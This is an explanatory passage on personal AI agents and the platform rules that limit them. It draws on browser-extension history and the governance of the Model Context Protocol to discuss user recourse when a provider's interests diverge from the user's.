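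A personal agent, meaning software that acts for its user across different services, could apply one set of instructions everywhere if those services allowed it. The experiments on Twitter feeds and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge all relied on browser extensions, and Gamba and colleagues describe how easily a company can limit such tools. In 2019 Google announced changes to what extensions can do in its Chrome browser. The new system still allowed ad blockers, but it required them to submit their filtering rules in advance and limited how many rules could be active at once. Firefox kept the older, more flexible system.

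Gamba and colleagues see a similar choice approaching for agents. Many agents connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024 and later gave to the Agentic AI Foundation. Technology providers sit on the foundation's governing board, where user organisations have no formal place. They accept that people can be well served without having any say. Spam filters, for example, improved greatly while outsiders lost the means to challenge how they worked. But the researchers worry that users without such means will have little recourse if a provider's interests later diverge from theirs. An agent told to keep its owner off a video app after eleven would need the cooperation, or at least the permission, of the company that runs the app.
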